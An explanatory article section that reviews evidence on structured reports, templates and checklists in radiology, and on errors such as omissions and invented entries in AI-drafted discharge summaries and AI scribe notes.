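AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*, a news article on the trial, says that the researchers assigned the trainees to the two groups at random. Before writing each report, every trainee watched a video in which Johnson went through the scan and explained the findings. The lower scores therefore probably reflect how the trainees reported the findings, not a failure to see them.

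The software's menus included every feature that counted towards the score, so missing options can't explain the result either. But the trainees had to choose a topic before its phrases appeared, and the software then assembled sentences from the phrases they picked. If a trainee never opened a menu, the finished report presumably had no blank to show the omission, unlike a form with required fields.

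Trainees also complained that the software was slow and stopped them from writing what they wanted, although only eight of the 18 answered the survey. Johnson graded all the reports herself and could probably tell the two kinds apart. The software is now old, but the trial is still a warning that making every item available doesn't mean people will use it.

*Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies and gave only this trial its highest grade for evidence. Several of the weaker studies had mixed results. In one, radiologists using a checklist template for neck scans after an injury missed no fewer fractures, but they missed fewer other findings. They would look for fractures in such patients anyway, so the checklist may have helped mainly with things they weren't already thinking about. In another study, a template for face scans did not improve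 trainees' accuracy, and trainees readily adopted only the mandatory checklists. In a third, prefilled templates alone changed neither the error rate nor dictation time.

The evidence about long-term use consists of opinions. *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine* reviews seven years of experience at one institution, where 51 doctors rated structured reports as more complete than free text but thought reports would always need some unstructured content.

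### How fields change where readers look

Fields can affect how readers examine an image as well as what they report. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of six radiology trainees and two medical students as they read 35 chest X-rays. Each person read the same X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. In the first session they typed free text, in the second they filled in a template, and in the third they corrected a template that an AI model had already filled in.

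| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per X-ray | 88 | 37 | 25 |

The empty template more than halved the time without a clear change in accuracy. Some of the speedup may have come from practice, because everyone used the three methods in the same order. Readers could also finish the template without considering every finding, since each field started as "none" or "normal". A reader who forgot to look for fluid around the lungs would have submitted a report recording that there was none.

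Readers using the templates tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at areas outside the heart and lungs. The templates had no fields for bones or for a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung and can show up at the top. The researchers scored only the findings on the templates, so it is unknown whether readers missed more problems in these areas. In terms of the earlier model, a template may lower the chance of noticing something it doesn't list.

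The AI's entries improved the readers' accuracy, but the readers still did worse than the AI alone, which scored 0.81. They must have changed some of its entries for the worse. Six of the eight readers had little trust in the AI.

### Teaching a fixed viewing order

Many radiology textbooks teach students to inspect every X-ray in the same order, for example the windpipe first and the bones last. The order is meant as a mental template, so that students check every part of the image. In *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tested whether this method prevents missed findings.

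They first tracked the eyes of 30 people reading five normal chest X-rays. The nine radiologists followed a more consistent order than the 11 medical students. They also looked at less of the image, 50% on average compared with 63%, seemingly because they knew which parts they could skip.

The researchers then randomly assigned 75 second-year students to three kinds of training. One group learned to inspect the image in a fixed order. Another learned to divide it into nine squares and inspect them all in any order. The third learned to look at whatever caught their attention. All the students then searched 22 X-rays containing 54 abnormalities.

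| Training | Share of image looked at | Abnormalities found | Seconds before first looking at an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 65% | 45% | 12.0 |
| All nine squares | 67% | 39% | 10.6 |
| Whatever caught their attention | 60% | 47% | 6.7 |

The fixed order did not help students find more abnormalities, and those who inspected all nine squares found significantly fewer than those who followed their attention. Kok and colleagues suggest that dividing the image by position rather than anatomy distracted students from the task. They also cite research in which radiologists looked at abnormalities for up to five seconds and still didn't report them. Pilots can similarly look at a switch without noticing its position, and a rule about where to look doesn't prevent this.

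The training was a single session, and students did not always follow the method, so longer practice might work better. But *Teaching systematic viewing to final-year medical students improves systematicity but not coverage* reports a similar result with 60 older students. Learning to view images in a fixed order made their viewing more consistent, but they didn't look at more of the image, and their detection improved no more than that of students taught to view without a system.

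A list of what to look for may be more useful. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 20 of 40 students a checklist that listed commonly missed problems, such as fluid around the lung, under each part of the body. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, and students without it found 41.9% (p = 0.04). The groups did not differ significantly on X-rays with one abnormality or none, but the test included only five of these.

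The benefit may not extend to experts. Both papers cite a study by Berbaum and colleagues in which a checklist made experienced radiologists do worse, apparently by disrupting their usual way of reading. The 2015 paper therefore recommends that readers search freely and then check their conclusions systematically, as pilots do when they set the switches from memory and then run the checklist.

### Stanford's AI discharge summaries

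When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for those who will continue the care. Stanford researchers built a tool called MedAgentBrief that drafts the main part, an account of the hospital stay, from the doctors' notes. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the draft's format came from a best-practice template that the hospital's doctors designed. The format includes a sentence on why the patient came in, a short overview of the stay and a section for each diagnosis. In *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, the first two have the headings "One-Liner" and "Brief Hospital Course".

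*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of an AI summary tool in one hospital unit in 2025. The tool emailed new drafts to doctors every day, and they used its text for 219 of 384 discharges. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two.

The omission figure may be too low, because it includes only gaps that doctors noticed. Doctors also rated only 12 of the 165 summaries they didn't use, compared with 88 of the 219 they did, and some of the unused ones may have been worse. Most of the problems seemed minor. *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, reports that doctors saw no potential for harm in 88 of the unedited summaries and only mild potential harm in another 11.

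In the remaining case, a doctor thought moderate harm was likely. The summary mentioned that the patient had switched from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have thought the tablets continued that treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk.

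This example shows why broad headings reveal few omissions. A section about an infection can contain several fluent sentences and omit the date treatment ended, without leaving a visible blank. Separate fields for each antibiotic's purpose and end date would make the gap visible. But a template with such narrow fields for every kind of treatment would be very long, and many of them would be irrelevant to most patients.

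The pilot doesn't show that the template was ineffective, because no group received summaries without it. Free-form drafts might have left out more.

### Fields the source can't fill

When the source has no answer for a required field, a language model can leave the field blank, state that the information is missing, or write something plausible. In their census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor explained that an examination wasn't possible, but the note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. The finding alone doesn't show whether a heading prompted the model to write this text or the model confused the patient's description with something the doctor saw.

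The scribes also invented patients' identities and dates. They had no patient record to take these from, whereas a scribe connected to a hospital's system could often copy them. Without these two kinds of error, the share of notes with a confirmed error would fall from 31.3% to 24.8%. Software can therefore prevent some of these errors by filling a field from the record instead of having the model write it.

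Other facts, such as whether the doctor examined the patient, can come only from the consultation. For these, a "not stated" option would at least let the model answer truthfully. It would have to mean only that the source lacks the information, because models that checked papers against reporting guidelines have confused "not reported" with "not applicable".

Researchers could test the "not stated" option by removing certain facts from transcripts and asking a model to fill in the same template with and without it. They would need to count both invented entries and facts that the model marked "not stated" even though they were in the transcript. A model that used the option too often would invent fewer entries but leave out more facts, and doctors might learn to skip over "not stated" when they saw it.
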